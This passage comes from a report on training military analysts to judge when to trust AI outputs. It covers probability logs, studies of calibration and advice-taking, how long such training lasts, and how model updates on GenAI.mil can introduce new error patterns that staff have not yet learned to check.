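Friedman's experiment with a two-minute lesson supports the same conclusion. A randomly chosen group of officials read about the overconfidence of earlier participants before starting. They scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the rest (lower is better), and 91% of the improvement came from greater caution. The gain was worthwhile for a two-minute lesson, but both groups still scored worse than someone who always answered 50%.

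### Probability terms in US intelligence

American intelligence analysts already have a standard vocabulary for probability. *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, defines seven bands from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%), with "likely" covering 55–80% and "very likely" 80–95%. Agencies must train analysts on the standards every year and review their reports against them. The directive doesn't explicitly require anyone to score the judgments against what happened, so an analyst could follow the standards for years without learning that only half the events they called "very likely" occurred. When Friedman had some officials answer in similar terms, the statements they called almost certain were true 68% of the time.

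The standards also distinguish the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for the judgment. Agencies have struggled to apply this distinction because the directive never defined confidence levels, according to the National Intelligence University (2024).

The chance that an AI output is right is another quantity that is easy to confuse with these. Suppose an AI summarizes a source as saying that an attack is unlikely. An analyst may be 95% sure that the summary is accurate and still expect an attack, because the source is poor. If the only question in a log is "How confident are you?", the answer would not show which of the two judgments it refers to.

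A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, calls the seven-band scale restrictive and says analysts seldom use it, partly because much of their best work is done in quick emails or phone calls. Staff would probably also resent entering a percentage for every AI output. Asking for percentages on a random sample of outputs would be less of a burden and would stop people from logging only the easy ones.

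### A probability log for AI outputs

A section could run the log like this:

1. Before starting, the trainer defines "right" for each type of output, for example as containing no error that would change the commander's decision.
2. The trainee reads an output and writes down the probability that it is right, before opening any sources.
3. The trainee makes whatever checks time allows, writes down a second probability, and accepts, rejects or refers the output.
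4. Someone who knows the answer marks the output right or wrong.
5. After about 100 outputs, the trainee sees the results for each type of task.

The first probability measures trust in the software, and the second shows what the check added. Suppose that one trainee's first probabilities for 120 outputs look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Task | Outputs | Average probability stated | Actually right | Gap |
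|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating routine reports | 40 | 75% | 36 (90%) | −15 points |
| Summarising reports | 40 | 85% | 32 (80%) | +5 points |
| Locating units with abbreviated designations | 40 | 85% | 16 (40%) | +45 points |
| All tasks | 120 | 82% | 84 (70%) | +12 points |

The trainee trusts the unit locations far too much and the translations too little, although the bottom row suggests mild over-trust. A general warning about AI would lower all three figures and worsen the under-trust of translations. Showing the trainee this table and reteaching the lesson on abbreviated designations would be better.

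With 40 outputs per task, chance alone could easily shift the share of correct outputs by 10 to 15 points. The gap for unit locations is therefore certainly real, the gap for translations is probably real, and the gap for summaries may be due to chance.

A trainee's average confidence in the summaries can be close to their actual accuracy even when the trainee can't tell which ones to trust. Suppose the trainee gave 95% to half of the summaries and 75% to the other half, and 16 of the 20 in each half were right. The trainee's Brier score would be 0.173, which is worse than the 0.160 they would have got by writing "80%" every time.

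A stated probability is still only a form of trust, so the log must also record what the trainee did. The two can be linked with a simple rule. If accepting a wrong output is *k* times as bad as rejecting a right one, the trainee should accept an output only when:

**probability that it is right > k ÷ (k + 1)**

If the commander sets *k* at 4, the threshold is 80%. A trainee who gives a unit location an 85% chance of being right will accept it, although such outputs are right only 40% of the time. A trainee who gives a translation a 75% chance will reject it, although 90% of translations are right. Both trainees need to correct their probabilities. But if a trainee writes "60%" and accepts the output anyway, better calibration won't help. The trainee may be short of time or reluctant to delay the briefing.

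### Learning from an AI's stated confidence

Preparing feedback takes work that might be unnecessary if people could learn from the confidence scores that software shows with its answers. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (November 2026) tested whether people can learn probability judgment by watching an AI's predictions. The 300 participants, all novices, estimated the chance that pictures of white blood cells showed a type of immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They judged 100 pictures and learned the right answer after each, then judged 100 more and saw an AI's prediction after each. Finally, they judged 180 pictures without help.

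All participants knew that the AI was right about 94% of the time. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Another saw corrected probabilities, which were well calibrated and mostly close to 0% or 100%. The third saw only its yes-or-no answers.

| What people saw | Calibration error of the AI's probabilities | Change in people's own calibration error |
|---|---|---|
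| Original, overcautious probabilities | 0.036 | Fell from 0.063 to 0.041 |
| Corrected probabilities | 0.005 | Essentially none |
| Verdicts only | – | Essentially none |

Training with the miscalibrated AI worked better because the novices were overconfident and its cautious probabilities made them less certain. An AI that is right 94% of the time should usually give high probabilities, but a novice who is right 70% of the time should not copy that confidence. The group that saw the cautious probabilities did not learn which cells were hard to judge, and its accuracy rose by about four percentage points, much like that of the other groups. As in Kelly and Mandel's course, people became less certain in general.

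For a military trainer, the finding is mainly a warning about confidence scores. An analyst who works for months with a display showing scores such as "0.94" may become more confident in their own judgments without those judgments improving. The paper cites an earlier experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's self-confidence moved closer to the AI's confidence.

Responding by making the software look less certain than it is would be risky. The paper distinguishes a signal meant for teaching from the model's true probability, and argues that the true probability should remain available and be disclosed accurately. It also cites evidence that people can make more accurate decisions with an AI when it appears more certain. A display that understates the model's confidence might therefore suit a classroom exercise but do harm in a live headquarters. The experiment also tested people in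 only one session, and it tested their own judgments of cells rather than their decisions about whether to believe the AI.

Using a language model doesn't reliably teach people when to doubt it. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025), 200 people wrote plans for events such as a camping trip and a staff retreat. They could ask GPT-4 for advice, and did for 81% of the plans. The researchers had secretly removed one important step from each piece of advice. People who took the advice included that step in 15% of their plans, compared with 30% for those who declined it.

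People's confidence in themselves or in the AI did not predict whether they would include the missing step, but those who asked for advice came away with more confidence in the AI. Because people chose whether to ask, weaker planners may have asked more often, which would explain part of the gap. In a second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not, and receiving it raised their confidence in both the AI and themselves. A planning staff could similarly become more confident in its software every week without discovering what the plans leave out. To correct this, somebody has to tell the staff which outputs were wrong.

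### When nobody knows the right answer

Kelly and Mandel list weather forecasters, racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players among the few groups with excellent calibration. All three get quick, clear feedback on whether they were right, but military staffs usually don't. Of the 3,881 judgments that Mandel and Barnes found in the Canadian reports, only 1,562 (40%) were forecasts with a numerical probability and a clear outcome. The rest included explanations of past events, predictions that depended on something else happening first, and forecasts too vague to score.

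Decisions also affect what a staff can find out about the software's accuracy. If a commander reinforces a bridge because the software predicts an attack there, the enemy may call off the attack, and the prediction will look wrong. If an analyst rejects a proposed target, nobody may ever check whether the software was right. A log that scores only outputs with known outcomes would then consist mostly of outputs the trainee accepted, and the trainee would rarely find out that they had rejected correct advice.

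Most feedback will therefore have to come from exercises with known answers, past cases or expert panels. Exercises give immediate and certain feedback, but they distort the error rate, which matters more for calibration than for detection sensitivity (d′). If a quarter of the outputs in an exercise are wrong, a perfectly calibrated trainee will rate them 75% likely to be correct on average. If the software is wrong only 2% of the time at work, a trainee who still averages 75% there will be underconfident in it by 23 percentage points. Trainers should use planted errors only to practise detection, and keep a separate log of outputs at the normal error rate for calibration.

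For that log, they can run the current model on old files and compare its answers with what later became known. This preserves the mistakes the software actually makes, but somebody has to remove everything written after the date of the decision, and trainees may remember what happened. The model may also have learned the outcome from its training data, in which case it will look more accurate on old cases than it is on new ones. The records can also be wrong. A file that relied on the outdated map of Minab would have marked the school as a correct target.

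Expert panels can judge recent outputs that have no recorded answer, but this takes many hours. If two experts spend ten minutes each on 120 outputs, the panel takes 40 hours, although a whole class can then use the results. Experts also disagree with each other. Mandel and Barnes had two outside specialists decide whether forecast events had happened, and they agreed on 90% of the 50 forecasts that both examined. If each specialist was independently wrong about 5% of the time, a trainee who was rightly certain of every output would appear to be wrong on one in twenty. The experts should not see the trainee's probability or the software's confidence score, because either could sway them.

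Courses of action have no certain right answer, but a panel can still judge whether a plan ignores a destroyed bridge or runs out of fuel. If the panel also rates how likely the plan was to succeed, the trainee's log will measure agreement with the panel, and the trainer should label the results that way.

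## How long training lasts and whether it survives a model update

A trainee's probability log covers one person's judgment of one model's work over a few weeks. By the next exercise, the trainee may have forgotten the lessons, moved to another job or logged in to find a new model. Each of these problems needs a different remedy, so a trainer should test for them separately:

| What the trainer wants to know | What to show trainees weeks or months later |
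|---|---|
| Does the skill remain? | The same kind of task, with outputs from the old model |
| Does it carry over to other work? | A different task, with outputs from the old model |
| Does it fit the new model? | The same kind of task, with outputs from the new model |

A single retest on the current model can't show whether trainees have forgotten their training or the update has made some of it out of date. To find out, the trainer has to save some unused outputs from the old model before it is replaced, then test trainees on outputs from both models. Trainees who still do well on the old outputs but badly on the new ones have kept the skill, though some of their lessons are out of date. Trainees who passed at the end of the course and now do badly on both have probably forgotten what they learned.

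### What remains after two or three months

No published trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have retested people weeks or months after teaching them when to accept a language model's advice. The French pupils took their test two days after the workshop, and the people who trained with an older diagnostic aid on a simulated plant took theirs a week after training.

The closest long-term evidence comes from training against common biases in intelligence analysis. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) describes two experiments funded by IARPA, the agency that sponsored the forecasting tournament. In a single session, participants either played a computer game for about an hour or watched a half-hour video. The biases included confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) and anchoring (giving too much weight to the first figure one sees). Either could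 lead an analyst to accept a wrong AI summary.

The video explained the biases, gave examples and suggested ways to avoid them. The game also had players make decisions, showed them how biased those decisions had been and gave them practice problems. The researchers measured the biases before the training, immediately after it, and again 8 or 12 weeks later. Medical Xpress (2016) reports these results for the second experiment:

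| | Reduction in bias immediately after training | Reduction 8 or 12 weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Game | 32% | 24% |
| Video | 25% | 19% |

Both groups kept about three-quarters of their improvement, so the game did better because players learned more initially, not because they forgot more slowly. They may have learned more partly because the game took twice as long. In the first experiment, the video's effect did not fade (19% immediately and 20% later).

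These results are encouraging for a single session, but they come from comparing two kinds of training, with no untrained group. Some of the improvement could therefore come from taking similar tests three times. The participants could probably also guess what the researchers were looking for, and they did not judge an AI's advice.

People who use a skill every day may keep it better. The trained volunteers in the forecasting tournament kept their advantage for months, but they were practising throughout. An officer who spends six months in a post without the software gets no practice. Even an analyst who uses it daily may read fewer original reports than before and slowly lose the reading skill needed to check the software's output.

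Until somebody measures how fast reliance training fades, a unit could reasonably retest its staff about every three months. If scores hardly fall, it can wait longer before the next test.

### Whether the skill carries over to other work

Training often helps only with the kind of problem it covered. Morewedge and colleagues cite research in which weather forecasters, who judge the chance of rain very well, were overconfident about general knowledge. The Berlin trainees who learned to notice missed faults still believed false diagnoses. A staff officer who learns to check AI summaries may likewise fail to check AI plans.

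*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested whether one of the debiasing games could help with a very different problem. Business students at HEC Paris played a detective game about finding a missing neighbour. In a separate class, with no mention of the game, they decided whether a motor-racing team should enter a race. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. The rewards favour racing, but two graphs, read together, show that the engine will almost certainly fail in cold weather.

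Of the 182 students who did the case after playing the game, 58.8% made the wrong choice and raced, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who did it before playing. The original abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* gives this reduction as 29%. The journal's current abstract gives it as 19%, which matches the raw figures.

This is better evidence of transfer than a questionnaire, because students had no reason to connect the case with the game. But students chose their own training sessions instead of being randomly assigned, and those who trained early scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking. Either more reflective students signed up sooner or the game made students more reflective. The effect remained after Sellier and colleagues adjusted for those scores and for grades. It also held among the 94 students who played within three days before or after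 the case, who were probably more alike.

The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. Students who had played up to 11 days earlier raced 56.8% of the time, compared with 63.2% for those who had played 43 to 52 days earlier. This difference could be due to chance, so the researchers found no sign that the effect faded. But only 57 students were in the 43-to-52-day group, and the 9-point gap between them and the untrained students could also be due to chance.

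The case also had only one right answer, the cautious one. A student who had only become more wary would have scored as well as one who had learned to weigh evidence. Sellier and colleagues checked this and found that lower confidence did not explain the result. However, in their written answers, trained students paid no more attention to temperature, the decisive evidence. They mainly gave fewer arguments for racing. A second version of the case, in which the engine was safe and racing was right, would have separated wariness from better judgment.

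The researchers acknowledge in PsyPost that the findings come from a single field experiment. A military school could run a stronger one by training officers on AI summaries and then, a month later, giving them an ordinary planning problem with both sound and flawed AI advice. If the officers had improved only at working with summaries, the school would need to train them separately on plans.

### How a more accurate model can make decisions worse

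A trainee who remembers all of their training can still do badly if the model changes. People learn where a model is reliable and stop checking it there, so an update that introduces errors in those areas can make their decisions worse overall, even if it improves the model elsewhere.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) introduced this problem with the example of a doctor whose software predicts which patients will return to hospital. The software is 95% accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and accepts the wrong predictions.

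To test the idea, the researchers had online workers play a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects were defective. For each object, players could accept Marvin's answer or choose a guaranteed correct answer and earn nothing. Accepting a right answer from Marvin earned them 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one lost them 16. Marvin was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a pattern, such as being wrong about blue squares. Players could learn the pattern only from the result of each round.

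Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85% for most players. For some of them, Marvin now failed on only some of the objects it had misjudged before, such as only *small* blue squares, and these players' scores improved. For others, Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously judged correctly. Those players did worse than players whose Marvin never improved, because they had to learn a new pattern.

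With the old Marvin, a player who knew the pattern would earn $3.20 from 100 objects by accepting the 80 right answers. If the updated Marvin's 15 new errors all fell among those 80 objects and the player kept accepting its answers on them, the total would drop to $0.20.

The game penalized new errors heavily, and players couldn't see for themselves whether an object was defective, whereas an experienced analyst might notice that a translation makes no sense. But players found out after every round whether they had been right, which helped them relearn. Headquarters staff may not learn of an error for weeks, if at all.

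Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves what users have learned:

**compatibility = cases that both models get right ÷ cases that the old model gets right**

A compatibility score of 1 means the new model makes no new errors. The researchers trained simple models to predict reoffending, hospital deaths and unpaid loans, then retrained them on 25 times as much data. The new models performed better, but their compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76. Adding a penalty for new errors during training raised compatibility, at first with little loss of accuracy.

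A follow-up, *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), adjusted this penalty to each user. Average results ranged from slightly worse than the general method to about 13% better, and they varied widely between users. Tailoring would be difficult on a platform with more than a million users, and colleagues in the same section would have different models to learn. Both studies predate ChatGPT. An armed force can't retrain a commercial language model, but it can ask suppliers to report new errors as well as average accuracy.

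### A worked example

Suppose that an intelligence section translates 1,000 reports with a model that is right 80% of the time. Its errors are mostly in the 250 reports that abbreviate a unit's designation. Analysts have learned this, so they check those 250 reports against the originals, catch 80% of the errors and accept the other 750 translations unchecked. The supplier then installs a model that is right 90% of the time (all the numbers are invented):

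| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the 250 reports that analysts check | 190 | 10 |
| Errors in the 750 reports that they accept | 10 | 90 |
| Accuracy of the model alone | 80% | 90% |
| Errors that analysts catch | 152 | 8 |
| Errors that reach the commander | 48 | 92 |
| Accuracy after checking | 95.2% | 90.8% |

The new model makes half as many errors as the old one, but almost twice as many reach the commander, even though the analysts still remember and follow their training. An overall compatibility score would not cause much concern either. If the ten old errors in the accepted reports remain, the new model still gets 720 of the 800 previously correct translations right, a score of 0.90.

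Telling analysts to check 250 of the other reports at random would help only a little, because they would catch about 24 errors and 76 would still reach the commander. The old model was less accurate, but its errors were easier to find. Suppose tests show that 75 of the new errors are in 250 reports that give a time relative to another event, such as "two hours after the bridge fell". If analysts checked those instead, they would catch 60 errors and let 40 through, fewer than before the update. The section needs to find the new pattern to benefit from the better model.

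If the section keeps making two random full checks an hour, it will eventually notice the change. In a 40-hour week, it would find about eight errors in the accepted reports instead of one. But at 40 reports an hour, about 136 other errors would get through that week, so it is better to test the model before anyone relies on it.

In the example, 48 errors in every 1,000 reports got past the analysts with the old model. A new model that is more than 95.2% accurate would make fewer than 48 errors per 1,000 reports, so fewer would get through even if analysts caught none of them, provided they didn't "correct" translations that were right. Fewer errors could still do more harm if they occurred in strike recommendations rather than routine translations.

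### How quickly the models change

GenAI.mil opened on December 9, 2025, with only Google's Gemini. Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) reports that by April users had a newer version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, eight weeks after Google's commercial customers got it. In June, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office moved the data from an older policy-search tool to the platform, starting with Gemini (CDAO, 2026). ChatGPT and Grok arrived on August 31. An officer who learned Gemini's weaknesses at launch would have had a new version of Gemini and two rival models to learn within nine months.

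Models can also change for reasons other than performance. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reports that the dispute that led the Pentagon to bar Anthropic also kept Claude off GenAI.mil. In August, a federal judge called the Pentagon's actions against the company "illegal and baseless". A staff that loses its model this way may get a replacement that is better at some tasks and worse at others.

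The official target is even faster. In its AI strategy of January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026) tells its digital and AI office to arrange for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release. It makes this a main criterion for buying models and requires measures of how fast they arrive. The strategy does not require anyone to retrain users or tell them what a new model gets wrong. If three suppliers each released four models a year, a staff would get a new model every month on average, and a retest three months after a course would nearly always involve a different model from the one used in training.

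A model's name may not be enough to identify what trainees are using. Grok has automatic, fast and expert modes, according to the Air Force Personnel Center, and these could fail in different cases. The Department of War is adding features to ChatGPT in stages. A defence official said in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) that the military version is separate from the commercial one. Trainers therefore can't assume that tests of the commercial version apply to the military one.

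Users can cause the same problem by switching models. The same official likes Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for text-based work, and wants people to be free to choose. That may suit experienced users, but an analyst who has learned where Gemini fails and opens ChatGPT for a second opinion is in much the same position as one whose model has been updated. The analyst needs a separate list of weaknesses for each model.

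### What to do after an update

A unit doesn't have to repeat its whole course every time the software changes. Habits that don't depend on how a particular model fails can stay, and the rest needs testing:

| Lesson | After an update |
|---|---|
| Estimating first, tracing claims to outside sources and searching for omissions | Keep |
| Referring a decision upward when evidence is missing | Keep |
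| Which tasks the model gets wrong | Retest |
| Error rates, and the checking priorities based on them | Retest |
| What the model's confidence scores mean | Retest |
| Prompts that worked well | Retest |
| Planted errors taken from the old model | Replace those that the new model would no longer make |

The unit could then follow this rule:

1. Before staff rely on the new model, run it on stored cases with known answers and compare its results with the old model's. Start with the types of output that staff accept without a full check.
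2. List the cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, look for patterns, and change the checking priorities to match.
3. If the priorities change, give staff a short exercise with the new errors. Include tasks on which the model has improved, so that people stop rejecting what is now good advice.
4. If the priorities don't change, keep to the normal schedule of retests.

A hundred cases of each type are enough for a first look. If the new model makes no errors in 100 cases, its true error rate for that type is probably below 3%, because a model with a 3% error rate would have about a 95% chance of making at least one error. For strike recommendations, 3% may be far too high, in which case the unit would need to test several hundred cases or fully check every output.

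Testing need not delay a new model for long. Gemini 3.1 Pro was available on the platform as a preview for several weeks before its full release, and a preview period like that would be a good time to run stored cases. If a model arrives without a preview, the commander can keep the old one for the most dangerous decisions, or order full checks of outputs that staff used to accept and reduce the flow of outputs to make time for the checks. Until the switch, though, the old model will keep making errors that the new one might avoid.

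The supplier knows when the model changes, so its contract should require it to notify the digital and AI office, which should tell every user the version and date. The January memo also orders each service and combatant command to appoint an AI Integration Lead. These leads would be well placed to run the tests and tell units which tasks the model now does more or less reliably. The unit's trainer can then turn the results into examples from the section's own work.

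The Pentagon can reach its users. On the day GenAI.mil opened, a pop-up on their computers read "I want YOU to use AI" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to*). When the office retired its policy-search tool, the Department of War told users when support would end and gave an address for questions. A notice about a new model should also list what users should check.

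A message that says only "The new model is more accurate" could lead users to rely on it too much, because even the West Point cadets followed an adviser more readily when they read that it was well tested. The intelligence section would do better with a notice such as "The new model, in use from Monday, reads unit designations well but often gets relative times wrong. Check those times against the original report."
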